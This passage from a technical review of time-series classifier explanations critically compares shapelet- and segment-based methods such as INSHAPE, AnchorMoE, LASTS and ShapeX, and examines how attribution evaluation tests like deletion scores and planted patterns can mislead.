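where β is the price of a cut. With the squared-error cost from earlier, leaving (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5) whole costs 24, while cutting it after the third point costs 0 + β. PELT therefore makes the cut if β is below 24. A second cut would save nothing and cost another β. INSHAPE's default cost function is more elaborate, but the trade-off is the same.

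A small transformer, the selector, then looks at each segment separately and returns a probability of keeping it. During training, a random draw with that probability sets the segment's gate to 1 or 0. Segments with a gate of 0 become zeros, and the others keep their values and positions. A second network, the predictor, classifies the result. It is an InceptionTime model, a deep convolutional network. Both networks learn together by minimising

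classification error + λ × (amount of the series kept),

so the selector learns to keep only what the predictor needs. A random draw has no gradient, so the training procedure uses an estimate of one.

Because the selected segments stay in place, the predictor can use their order and spacing. Lee and colleagues tested how much this matters on two artificial datasets in which every series contains two peaks of 11 time steps. In one, the class depends on whether the upward or the downward peak comes first, and in the other on whether the peaks are 20 or 50 steps apart. Four earlier shapelet models with shapelets of 11 steps scored between 0.50 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. They could classify the series perfectly with shapelets long enough to span both peaks, but these no longer isolate the parts that matter.

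INSHAPE's global explanation comes from a separate step after training. Lee and colleagues collect the selected segments of all training series and group them into 5 to 15 clusters per class, using dynamic time warping to compare segments of different lengths. They take the cluster centres, minus near-duplicates, as the class-level patterns and count how often each pattern occurs in each class. On the heartbeat dataset ECG5000, two of the five classes share a pattern near the start and differ mainly in which pattern is more common later.

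The predictor doesn't use these class-level patterns, so by the definition used so far they are a post-hoc explanation, even though the selection of segments is intrinsic. Lee and colleagues tested the patterns by replacing each selected segment with the nearest pattern. Accuracy on 18 datasets fell from 0.87 to 0.81, which is still higher than any of the six competing methods. The drop shows that the patterns lose some of the information the predictor relies on.

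### What INSHAPE's results establish

On the UCR datasets, INSHAPE averaged an accuracy of 0.84 with 2.4 non-overlapping segments per series, a much shorter explanation than a list of hundreds of distances. Because its predictor trains on series with zeroed stretches, such series are not out-of-distribution for it, whereas the series LIME or SHAP creates by removing segments usually are for an ordinary classifier.

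However, the segments are long. Together they cover 49% of the series, about as much as the top two shapelets of the earlier models, and an average segment takes up a fifth of the series. In a heartbeat, one segment could contain several features that a cardiologist would distinguish. Lee and colleagues report that the patterns for ECG5000 lie in or near the QRS complex, the sharp spike that doctors use to recognise abnormal beats. This is reassuring, but segments that cover half of a heartbeat would often include the spike by chance, and the comparison doesn't show how often.

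INSHAPE also doesn't explain how its predictor uses the segments. The user learns which parts of the series the network received, but not whether it relied on a level, a slope or the gap between two peaks, or whether any segment counted against the predicted class. SHAP values for the selected segments would show whether any counted against the class, and they would take little computation because three segments have only eight combinations.

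The zeros can also carry information. Suppose the selector learned to keep the first segment of every faulty recording and the second segment of every normal one. The predictor could then separate the classes by the position of the zeros alone, without using the values in the selected segments. The selector processes one segment at a time, which makes this pattern harder to learn but doesn't rule it out. Lee and colleagues' statement that the classification depends only on the selected segments is therefore slightly too strong.

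The accuracy comparison also needs checking, because Lee and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves. They used the same 128 datasets and the same training, validation and test proportions as *Learning Soft Sparse Shapes for Efficient Time-Series Classification* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SoftShape.

| Method | Accuracy according to Lee and colleagues | Accuracy according to Liu and colleagues |
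|---|---|---|
| INSHAPE | 0.841 | – |
| SoftShape | 0.840 | 0.933 |
| ShapeConv | 0.748 | 0.769 |
| InceptionTime | – | 0.918 |
| Random dilated shapelets (RDST) | – | 0.890 |

The two sets of results are close for ShapeConv but differ by 0.093 for SoftShape. If Liu and colleagues' figures are right, INSHAPE is well behind SoftShape. It is also behind RDST, which draws its shapelets at random and which Lee and colleagues did not test. An InceptionTime network that takes the whole series as input scores 0.918, so restricting the same kind of network to selected segments may lower the score by up to eight percentage points. Lee and colleagues also tested a SoftShape variant that discards the low-ranked segments. It scored 0.782, while Liu and colleagues report 0.912 for keeping only the top-ranked segments.

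Some of the results for individual datasets look wrong. ShapeNet scores 0.98 on a gesture dataset with 26 classes, where no other method exceeds 0.66. But it scores 0.42 on TwoLeadECG, which has two classes and on which INSHAPE makes no errors. Some values in the ShapeNet column may be in the wrong rows. That would not affect ShapeNet's average, but it would affect the rankings and the number of datasets on which INSHAPE wins.

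The multivariate results are easier to trust because Lee and colleagues' score for the shapelet bottleneck model on the 30 UEA datasets, 0.728, is close to the 0.726 that Wen and colleagues published. INSHAPE scored slightly higher, at 0.743, but did at least as well as the bottleneck model on only 16 of the 30 datasets. The finding about short lists of shapelets has stronger support, since the bottleneck model's score on these datasets fell from 0.728 to 0.29 when it was restricted to its top three shapelets.

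Lee and colleagues also found that INSHAPE's accuracy depends on how the series is divided. On 18 datasets, it scored 0.87 with PELT and at most 0.80 with fixed-length segments. Papadeas and colleagues had found equal segments hard to beat for SHAP, but they were explaining finished classifiers, whereas INSHAPE's boundaries determine the classifier's input. INSHAPE's accuracy also varied irregularly between 0.79 and 0.87 as β changed, so differences of a few points may be noise.

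### A contribution for every segment

AnchorMoE supplies what INSHAPE lacks, a signed contribution from each segment to each class. Xie and colleagues send each segment to a few of several small networks, called experts. The experts return scores for the classes, and a gate estimates how reliable each segment is. The total for class c is

u_c = Σ π_p ℓ_p,c, with π_p = s_p / Σ s,

where ℓ_p,c is the experts' score for segment p, s_p is the segment's reliability, and π_p is its share of the total reliability.

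Two segments with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and class scores of 2 and −1 contribute 1.8 and −0.1, for a total of 1.7. If noise lowers the first segment's reliability to 0.1, each segment has half of the total reliability, and the contributions become 1.0 and −0.5. The second segment then counts five times as much against the class, although it has not changed.

This dependence on other segments matters most when patterns interact. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that adding up segments limits the model's ability to capture interactions. In the example where an echo counts only after a knock, the model would have to learn the rule through quantities that the segments share, such as these reliabilities. The effect would then be counted in the sum as the echo segment's contribution, even though it requires both the knock and the echo.

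Xie and colleagues also point out that a decomposition can be exact even if the model relies on poor evidence. If the model uses background noise, the decomposition will faithfully show that. They therefore tested whether the contributions fall on the relevant points, using four artificial datasets in which short patterns of 16 time steps determine the class. They measured this with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every relevant point ranks above every irrelevant one.

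With one relevant pattern per series, AnchorMoE scored 0.58, compared with 0.35 for the best post-hoc method, 0.26 for integrated gradients and 0.20 for random scores. With two relevant patterns and a conspicuous irrelevant one, AnchorMoE scored 0.80 and integrated gradients 0.73. The first dataset puts some methods at a disadvantage because one channel of every series also contains a weak, class-dependent shift in level that the test counts as irrelevant. A classifier may well use that shift, and an explanation that correctly reported this would score lower.

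### When the evidence is a missing pattern

INSHAPE and AnchorMoE both highlight stretches of the series, which works only when the evidence is a pattern that is present. Sometimes the absence of a pattern distinguishes a class. For example, a technician may call a recording normal because it contains no knock, and highlighting any one stretch of the recording can't show that.

In *Fast, Interpretable, and Deterministic Time Series Classification With a Bag-of-Receptive-Fields*, Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues (2024) classify a series by counting the patterns in it. Their model slides windows of several lengths along the series, with some windows skipping points at regular intervals, and converts each window into a SAX word. The letters are 0 for low, 1 for medium and 2 for high, relative to the window's own mean and spread. With four letters per word, the window (1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5)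 becomes 0112, a gradual rise. A linear classifier then uses the count of each word, and SHAP divides the classifier's output among these counts.

For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of a count is

φ = w × (count − average count),

where w is the word's weight. (The model compresses large counts first, which this example ignores.) Suppose 0112 has a weight of −0.05 for a class and occurs four times in an average series. A series without it gets −0.05 × (0 − 4) = +0.20 towards that class. The absence earns credit only because the average series contains the word. With a reference of zero occurrences, the attribution would be zero.

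The local explanation uses a saliency map to spread each word's contribution over the time points where the word occurs. For words that don't occur, Spinnato and colleagues draw a typical example from other series. They demonstrate this on Cylinder-Bell-Funnel, an artificial dataset whose classes are a plateau, a gradual rise and a gradual fall. For one Cylinder series, the map highlights the plateau between about the 30th and the 90th time step. Next to the map is the missing word 0112, which resembles the slope of a Bell. Its absence is strong evidence for Cylinder. The global explanation plots the word counts for all series. Bells often contain 0112 more than ten times, while a few occurrences are weak evidence of the class.

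The saliency map can show contributions with the wrong sign when some are positive and others negative. The method adds each word's full contribution to every point the word covers, then rescales the map so that its total equals the sum of the contributions. Suppose one word contributes +0.2 and covers 4 points, and another contributes −0.1 and covers 10 different points. The raw map sums to 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, but the contributions sum to +0.1, so the scaling factor is −0.5. The rescaled map then shows the supporting word as evidence against the class and the opposing word as evidence for it. Dividing each contribution by the number of points its word covers, as Papadeas and colleagues do for segments, would give 0.05 and −0.01 per point and avoid the reversal.

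Counting also records how often a pattern occurs, which a shapelet distance doesn't. The procedure involves no randomness, so every run gives the same explanation. The classifier's accuracy averaged 0.80 on 158 datasets, statistically tied with the shapelet transform's. RDST was more accurate on 103 of them, and its average over all 158 was 0.03 higher. But the counting method uses a great many words. Three letters allow 6,561 eight-letter words for each type of window, so a picture of the top few again leaves out the rest.

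Missing patterns can also matter in real data. FingerMovements contains brain recordings from 28 electrodes, and the task is to predict whether a person is about to press a key with the left or the right hand. For one left-hand recording, the saliency map was too diffuse to single out any moment, but the missing patterns were more specific. In half of the 12 channels shown, the most important missing pattern was the word 20, a drop from high to low. Across the dataset, its absence at three electrodes pointed to the left hand, while its absence at an electrode on the back of the head pointed to the right.

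Spinnato and colleagues took this as a hint that the same word can mean different things in different regions. When they summed the counts separately for the two electrodes at the back and the 26 others, accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.61. That is still not far above guessing between two classes, so even a correct explanation of the classifier may reveal little about how the brain prepares a movement.

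## Explaining any classifier with shapelets

Shapelets can also provide post-hoc explanations for a classifier that doesn't use them, such as a convolutional network already running in a hospital. A separate procedure finds short patterns and tests how the trained classifier's output depends on them. The classifier keeps its accuracy, but because the explanation is produced separately, it can misdescribe how the classifier works.

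### Rules about present and absent patterns

*Explaining Any Time Series Classifier* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) introduced LASTS, which explains a prediction with a rule about the patterns a series must and must not contain. *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* (Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) extended it to multivariate series. Like LIME, LASTS fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on many series similar to the one being explained, but it generates those series with a variational autoencoder instead of by removing segments.

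1. Compress the series into a short code. In one example, two numbers represent 128 time points.
2. Draw 10,000 codes around it, turn them back into series and ask the classifier for their labels. Halve the search radius until no label changes, then take the closest series found so far that belongs to another class.
3. Draw 500 new codes around that series, near the point where the class changes, and label them in the same way.
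4. Find the subsequences that best separate the labels, and record which of them each series contains.
5. Train a decision tree on this record. Read off a factual rule for the predicted class and a counterfactual rule, which changes as few conditions as possible to reach another class.

The subsequences can be SAX words or learned shapelets. A shapelet counts as present if its distance to the series is below a threshold. LASTS needs only labels, so it can also explain ROCKET paired with a linear classifier that returns no probabilities. For one heartbeat that ROCKET classified as normal, the factual rule required two subsequences. The counterfactual rule, for the class "premature ventricular contraction", required the first to be present and the second to be absent.

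LASTS also produces a saliency map by taking the difference, at each time step, between the autoencoder's reconstructions of the original series and of the closest series from another class. If the reconstructions are (0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 3, 1), the map is (0, 0, 2, 0). The map can mark parts of the series that the classifier doesn't use. For example, if knocks and echoes grow and shrink together in the training data, the autoencoder will tend to weaken both at once, and the map will then mark the echo even if the classifier uses only the knock.

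Spinnato and colleagues measured how often the tree agreed with the classifier. Across four datasets and two classifiers, trees based on SAX words agreed on 98–100% of the series, and trees based on shapelets agreed on 84–100%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the test applies each tree only to the series it explains, so a tree that always returned the classifier's label for that series would score 100%.

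The precision of the rules is more informative. For ROCKET on 15 datasets, 91–100% of the artificial series that satisfied a factual rule belonged to the stated class. A rule that accepted every series would have a precision of about 50%, because LASTS balances the classes. However, the tree learned from these same artificial series, so precision on new ones would probably be lower.

The autoencoder also limits what LASTS can find. It smooths away noise, so a classifier that relies on fine detail may classify the rebuilt series differently. On Libras, a dataset of hand movements, ROCKET gave the original and the rebuilt series the same label in only 91% of cases.

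### How ShapeX works

ShapeX uses shapelet matches as the parts of a SHAP explanation. *ShapeX* describes the method as one training step and four steps for each explanation.

1. Learn a small set of shapelets of equal length from the training series and their true labels. The training objective rewards shapelets that predict the label, resemble the stretches they match and differ from each other.
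2. Slide the shapelets along the series to be explained. At each time step, convert their match scores into activations that add up to 1.
3. For each shapelet, collect the time points where its activation exceeds a threshold. These form one part.
4. Remove a part by replacing it with a straight line between its first and last values.
5. Compute the Shapley value of each part from the classifier's outputs. Divide its absolute value by the number of points in the part to get a score for each point.

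To save time, step 5 combines a part only with parts connected to it, directly or through others.

The activations in step 2 are relative to the other shapelets' scores. If three shapelets have match scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first gets an activation of 0.67. With scores of −5, −8 and −8, it gets 0.91, although it fits much worse. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore select the first shapelet only in the second case.

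If the part runs from time s to time e, the straight line in step 4 is

rₜ = xₛ + (t − s) / (e − s) × (xₑ − xₛ).

The stretch (2, 5, 9, 5, 4) becomes (2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4), which removes the peak without creating a jump at either end. But the stretch (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) doesn't change. If a classifier recognises a class by a steady rise and the part covers only that rise, the part's Shapley value is zero. The absolute value in step 5 also hides whether a part counted for or against the class.

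### Results on heartbeats, artificial data and the UCR archive

The main test on real data used recordings from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, each 360 points long, with the QRS complexes marked as the relevant regions. The classifiers had to recognise atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, as in the AnchorMoE tests. TimeX++ is a later version of the mask-learning method TimeX, designed to keep altered series closer to the training data.

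| Method | Transformer | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| TimeX | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| TimeX++ | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| ShapeX | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

ShapeX also led on four artificial datasets in which the class depends on the number or type of short patterns inserted into a series of 800 points. On the one where the type matters and the patterns are no taller than their surroundings, it scored 0.61 for the transformer, against 0.25 for the next-best method. These datasets suit ShapeX because it assumes that recurring short patterns determine the class.

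The UCR datasets don't mark which regions matter, so *ShapeX* used an occlusion test on 112 of them. The test replaces the lowest-ranked points first and tracks the classifier's performance, which should fall slowly if the explanation has ranked the important points highly. ShapeX had the best average performance at every share of replaced points and came first on more datasets than any other method, though no method came first on every dataset. Part of this advantage may come from ShapeX giving high scores to continuous stretches, which stay intact until late in the test. A method with scattered high scores leaves a jagged series that may confuse the classifier even if the ranking is good. Randomly placed stretches of the same length would have been a useful control.

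The ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, show where the heartbeat score comes from.

| Version of ShapeX | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.72 |
| Zeros instead of a straight line | 0.71 |
| Activations used directly as the saliency map | 0.70 |
| No term keeping shapelets different from each other | 0.37 |
| No term keeping shapelets close to the data | 0.24 |
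| No encoder, the small attention network that refines the shapelets | 0.21 |

Swapping the shapelet-learning stage for ShapeFormer, an existing shapelet classifier, lowered the score to 0.47. The quality of the shapelets therefore matters far more than the replacement values.

### Does ShapeX explain the classifier or the data?

The version that uses activations directly computes its map from only the series and the learned shapelets, without querying the classifier. It still scores 0.70, more than TimeX++, which does use the classifier. Most of ShapeX's score on heartbeats therefore reflects how well its shapelets locate QRS complexes. The shapelets could locate these complexes just as well if the classifier ignored them.

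The identical scores for the three networks fit this interpretation, because an explanation that mainly described the data would not change much from one network to another. *ShapeX* presents this stability as robustness, and all three networks may rely on the QRS complex.

Removing the Shapley values made the explanations worse. The area under the recall curve, which measures how much of the marked region an explanation recovers, fell from 0.70 to 0.38. On the artificial dataset where the number of tall patterns determines the class, the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.81 to 0.70.

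Learning shapelets from the true labels is a problem when the classifier uses a shortcut. Suppose most patients at one hospital are ill, the hospital's equipment adds a faint hum to the recordings, and the network relies on that hum. If the shapelets match only heartbeats, no part isolates the hum, so heartbeats will rank highest even if masking them hardly changes the output. Reporting the unscaled Shapley values would reveal this, because they would all be small.

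A simple improvement would be to train the shapelets on the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. This would help most where the two differ. LASTS already does something similar by searching for patterns that separate the labels the classifier has assigned.

*CoLaX* builds on ShapeX to handle patterns whose meaning depends on context. The same spike in a heartbeat, for example, may mean one thing during exercise and another at rest. CoLaX multiplies each pattern's activation by a weight computed from the whole series before it applies the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an activation of 0.8 forms a part if the weight is 0.9 but not if it is 0.3. On artificial data in which a pattern's relevance depends on its context, CoLaX's area under the precision–recall curve was on average 30% higher than the strongest competitor's.

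Shapley values already depend on context, because the classifier also processes the rest of the series. CoLaX changes which stretches can receive a value. It also learns its patterns with a classification objective separate from the classifier being explained, so the same doubt applies.

### What the causal claim covers

The abstract of *ShapeX* states that its explanations reveal causal relationships, not just correlations. The supporting proof concerns the conditional average treatment effect, which in statistics is the average change a treatment produces among cases with given characteristics. Here the treatment is keeping a part instead of masking it, and the outcome is the classifier's output. The proof shows that a part's Shapley value equals the average effect of keeping it over combinations of the other parts.

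That is true almost by definition, and the same argument works without shapelets, for segments of equal length or even single time points. An average over combinations also may not match the effect in any one of them, as with segment B of the toy classifier. *ShapeX* acknowledges that the average covers even fewer combinations when the method considers only connected parts.

The claim is about what causes the classifier's output, not about causes in the world. In the hum example, masking the hum would change the network's output, so the hum would have a causal effect on the prediction, but it doesn't cause illness. *ShapeX* blurs this distinction in a case study of finger-bone outlines taken from X-rays. The method highlighted the growth-plate region, which doctors use to judge whether a bone is mature. This agreement with medical knowledge is encouraging, but the Shapley values show only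 that the classifier's output changes when a straight line replaces that region.

### Are equal-length segments good enough?

*ShapeX* also tested equal-length segments in place of its shapelet matches and found them clearly worse. In the same year, Papadeas and colleagues found equal-length segments as good as nearly all the alternatives, though their experiment differed from the *ShapeX* one in almost every respect.

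| | ShapeX | Papadeas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Transformer | MiniRocket, QUANT, random forest, residual network |
| Datasets | 2 | 5 |
| Alternative to equal segments | Stretches that match shapelets learned from labels | Segments from seven methods that ignore the labels |
| Coverage | Only the matched stretches | The whole series |
| Replacement values in the explanation | Straight line | Zeros or the training average |
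| Test | Replace the lowest-ranked points first | Replace the highest-ranked points first; one metric also restores them |

The most important difference between the two comparisons is the method tested against equal segments, because only shapelet learning looks for patterns that tell the classes apart. Both results can therefore be correct, since using the labels to set boundaries may improve on equal segments a lot even if using the data alone improves on them little.

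The replacement values could also have put equal segments at a disadvantage in the ShapeX experiment. A short segment of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so replacing it with a line hardly changes the series and leaves little change for the Shapley values to measure. Replacing the same segment with zeros would produce a large change. The experiment also used only two datasets, so the choice of data may have affected the results as much as the method did.

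A decisive experiment on the source of ShapeX's advantage would explain the same trained classifiers, including a transformer and MiniRocket, and vary only the segments. It would compare segments of equal length, change-point segments, shapelet matches learned from the true labels, shapelet matches learned from the classifier's predictions, and random stretches as long as the shapelet matches. It would keep the number of segments, the replacement values and the Shapley estimator the same, and replace points in both orders. If the random stretches did as well as the shapelet matches, the advantage would come from scoring a few continuous stretches rather than from finding the right ones.

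The experiment would also need a classifier that is known to rely on a particular pattern. Each series could contain two patterns, either of which reveals the class, with noise covering the first during the classifier's training. The classifier would then have to rely on the second, but shapelets learned from the series without that noise could match either. An explanation that ranked the first pattern highly would therefore describe the data rather than how the classifier makes its predictions.

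## How explanations are tested and how the tests mislead

The experiment just proposed would combine the two main tests of explanations. In one, researchers plant a known pattern in artificial series and check whether an explanation identifies it. In the other, the deletion test, they replace the points that an explanation ranks highest and measure how the classifier's output changes. Either test can give a poor explanation a high score or a good one a low score.

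### Planting a known pattern

Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, describes software that builds test series as a sum,

x = n + f,

where n is a background such as noise, and f is zero except in a short window that holds the class's pattern. The software records the window, so every point in it counts as relevant and every other point as irrelevant.

The test then treats the explanation like a search engine. It selects all points whose attribution exceeds a threshold and computes two numbers. Precision is the share of selected points that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant points that it selected. Suppose a series has eight points, the pattern occupies points 3 to 5, and the attributions are (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0, 0). Lowering the threshold gives:

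| Points selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4, 3, 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4, 3, 6, 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The area under the precision–recall curve, which the AnchorMoE and ShapeX tests used, summarises all thresholds in one number. A random ranking scores roughly the share of points that are relevant, so long patterns produce higher scores by chance. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, correct for this with

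(area − share) / (1 − share),

which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. An area of 0.6 becomes 0.50 if the pattern covers 20% of the series, but only 0.33 if it covers 40%.

Other scores are less strict. Relevance mass accuracy is the fraction of total attribution that falls inside the window, here 1.6 out of 2.0, or 0.8. The pointing game only checks whether the single highest attribution falls inside the window.

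All these scores are valid only if the classifier relies on the whole pattern and nothing else. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) object in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* that a well-trained network may need only a fraction of it. Suppose the pattern is a plateau of 60 points, and the network detects it by the jump at either end. A faithful explanation would mark a handful of points and have a recall below 10%. An explanation that marked the whole plateau would get a perfect score, although the network does not use most of it.

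The classifier may also use something outside the window. Baer warns that generating the data can introduce accidental differences between the classes, and rescaling is one way this can happen. In one of the 2025 study's datasets, a plateau of height 2 lasts 30 of 150 points in class 0 and 60 in class 1, on top of noise with a variance of 1. If the software then rescales each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the background averages about −0.31 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1. A network could tell the classes apart from the background alone, which the test counts as irrelevant.

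This might explain why integrated gradients did worse than chance on the class with the longer plateau, with a corrected score of −0.10 for both networks tested. Baer and colleagues suggest instead that explanations of a plateau concentrate on its edges. That would explain a low score, but less easily one below zero.

### Deleting and inserting points

A deletion test needs no planted pattern, so it also works on real data. For the three-segment toy classifier, a correct explanation ranks B first, C second and A last. Replacing the segments in that order, and then in the opposite order, gives these outputs:

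| Segments replaced | Highest-ranked first | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The degradation score is the average gap between the two columns after each replacement, here (0.80 + 0.40 + 0) / 3 = 0.40. An explanation that wrongly ranked C above B would score 0.13. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and a negative score means replacing the lowest-ranked points did more damage than replacing the highest-ranked ones.

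An insertion test starts with the fully replaced series and restores the highest-ranked parts first. The output should rise quickly, and here it goes from 0.10 to 0.50, 0.90 and 0.90. These are the values in the right-hand column, read from bottom to top. Restoring the highest-ranked parts first produces the same altered series as deleting the lowest-ranked parts first, in reverse order, so a test that deletes in both orders already includes insertion.

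Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how an explanation ranks the segments. LIME, SHAP and TIMING gave B and C different attributions but ranked the segments in the same order. All three would get the same score of 0.40, so the test can't show which of them divided the credit best.

The main weakness is that the altered series are out-of-distribution. In their early experiments, Šimić and colleagues saw probabilities drop from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whichever points they replaced. If a test only deletes the highest-ranked points first, such a drop makes every explanation look excellent, even a random one. Repeating the test with the lowest-ranked points first exposes the problem, because both curves fall together and the degradation score is close to zero. Šimić and colleagues therefore advise against relying only on deleting the highest-ranked points first.

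Milder replacement values can introduce their own bias. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 explanation methods on networks that classify heartbeats. The top-ranked 30% of points were replaced in 30 steps with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus a little noise. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, performed best. Replacing the points it ranked highest reduced the networks' area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well they separate the classes, to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. With most other methods, it fell only to about 0.75.

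Interpolation probably helps any method that marks long, unbroken stretches, because deleting a long stretch removes its shape, while deleting scattered points hardly changes a smooth curve. SmoothGrad also did poorly in another of the study's experiments, which randomized the network's learned weights layer by layer. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should then lose all resemblance to the original. Most methods' maps did, but SmoothGrad's still partly resembled the original even after every layer was random.

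### How opposing points cancel out

Many deletion tests replace all the top-ranked points together and compare the output before and after. Jang and colleagues, who developed TIMING, point out that if some of these points support the prediction and others oppose it, their effects cancel. This would happen even if the replacement values were perfect.

Suppose a classifier with two classes returns

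p = 0.50 + 0.30a − 0.30b + 0.05c + 0.05d

for the predicted class, where each letter is 1 if that point is intact and 0 if the test has replaced it. The intact series scores 0.60. Points a and b matter most, so a good explanation ranks them first. A poor one might start with c and d.

| First two points replaced | Output after one | Output after two | Overall change | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
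| a, b (good ranking) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| c, d (poor ranking) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The overall change favours the poor ranking, while adding up the individual changes favours the good one. Jang and colleagues turn this sum into a score, the cumulative prediction difference:

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, with k running from 0 to K − 1.

Here xₖ is the series after the test has replaced the k points with the largest absolute attributions, and F returns the probabilities of all classes. The bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. With two classes, both probabilities change by the same amount, so the good ranking scores 1.20 and the poor one 0.20. Cumulative prediction preservation is the same sum computed with the lowest-ranked points replaced first, and smaller values are better.

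An experiment on the MIMIC-III intensive-care data shows how much the old measurement depends on the signs of the attributions. Jang and colleagues ranked the same integrated-gradients attributions in two ways. When they removed the top 10% of points by absolute size, the network kept 97.4% of its predictions, which suggests a poor explanation. When they removed the top 10% by signed value, so that supporting points went first, it kept only 85.5%.

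### The ranking on MIMIC-III reverses

Jang and colleagues then compared 14 methods, using both the older measures and their own. Two of the competitors, Extrmask and ContraLSP, learn masks. Four older measures remove or keep the top-ranked 20% of values all at once:

- Accuracy is the share of predictions that stay the same after the removal, so lower is better.
- Cross-entropy measures how far the new probabilities depart from the original predictions, so higher is better.
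- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after the removal, so higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in that probability when the test keeps only the top-ranked values, so lower is better.

The table multiplies comprehensiveness and sufficiency by 100, as Jang and colleagues do. The last column gives the results of removing 50 values one at a time. All removed values are replaced with zero.

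| Method | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Cumulative prediction difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.932 | 0.485 | 23.4 | −8.4 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 0.301 | 12.7 | −7.1 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.988 | 0.103 | −0.3 | −1.9 | 0.071 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.975 | 0.136 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.327 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.974 | 0.132 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.136 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.366 |

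Extrmask leads on three of the four older measures, and ContraLSP leads on accuracy. On the new measure, both fall well behind integrated gradients, and ContraLSP drops to last place. Extrmask also trails integrated gradients when the classifier is a convolutional network (0.480 against 0.925) or a transformer (0.052 against 0.103), so the reversal doesn't depend on one kind of classifier.

Jang and colleagues say the reversal occurs because mask methods give no importance to points that oppose the prediction. This is a fault only if the user wants to know about those points. A doctor who asks which measurements suggest that a patient will die may be satisfied with supporting evidence alone, which is what the older measures reward. But Extrmask doesn't clearly win even when only supporting evidence counts. In the experiment with the top 10%, the network kept 93.0% of its predictions with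 Extrmask's ranking, compared with 85.5% for integrated gradients ranked by signed value.

LIME's low score of 0.071 on MIMIC-III is weak evidence about how it performs when applied to a few segments, because each input has 1,536 values and LIME needs many samples to separate that many effects. On an artificial dataset with 300 values per input, LIME did as well as integrated gradients (0.195 against 0.196). On another with 600, no method beat its 0.163.

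The two kinds of test also disagree on the artificial datasets. On the first dataset, Extrmask and ContraLSP were the most precise at finding the points that generated the labels, but they had lower cumulative scores than LIME and integrated gradients.

### Can the cumulative score mislead too?

Jang and colleagues warn that a method could inflate the score by alternating between supporting and opposing points. For example, a classifier might add up evidence and convert the total s into a probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). If two points contribute +2 each and two contribute −2 each, then s = 0 and the probability is 0.50. All four points have the same absolute attribution, so any order is a correct ranking.

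| Order of removal | Probabilities | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|
| +, +, −, − | 0.50, 0.12, 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | 0.96 |
| +, −, +, − | 0.50, 0.12, 0.50, 0.12, 0.50 | 1.52 |

Alternating between positive and negative points keeps the total in the range where the probability changes sharply, which raises the score by more than half without improving the explanation. Jang and colleagues ask users not to reorder points by sign, but a ranking can also alternate by chance.

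Another weakness of the score is that it counts every fluctuation as a success. If replacing one point creates a spike that lowers the output, and replacing the next point removes the spike, the test adds both changes to the score. Šimić and colleagues instead interpret such fluctuations as a possible sign of unsuitable replacement values or a wrong ranking.

A test that replaces values with zeros may also favour methods that use zero as their reference, because both measure what happens when values move to zero. These methods give no attribution to a value that is already zero, and removing it in the test changes nothing. A mask method that picks such values uses up some of its removals without affecting the classifier's output.

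Jang and colleagues repeated the MIMIC-III comparison with averages as the replacement, this time removing 10% of the values.

| Method | Zeros | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.305 | 0.154 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.522 | 0.250 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.549 | 0.243 |
| TIMING | 0.597 | 0.250 |

Integrated gradients still leads Extrmask, though the lead shrinks from 80% to 58%. The ranking among the gradient methods changes more. TIMING's advantage over integrated gradients nearly disappears, as it did when the test removed 50 values, and GradientSHAP matches TIMING. This comparison doesn't include LIME. Two other datasets, Wafer and Freezer, provide no additional check because every method scores the same with zeros as with averages, as one would expect if the series already average zero.

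Whether a method uses the same kind of replacement values as the test can matter much more than this. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) present GRAIL, a relative of SHAP that fills gaps using a generative model. They scored each method by how well its attributions matched the effect of removing each part, with a negative score being worse than no match. They ran the test once with generated replacements and once with less realistic ones. On artificial data, GRAIL scored 0.87 with generated values and −0.18 with the others, while integrated gradients scored −0.29 and 0.57.

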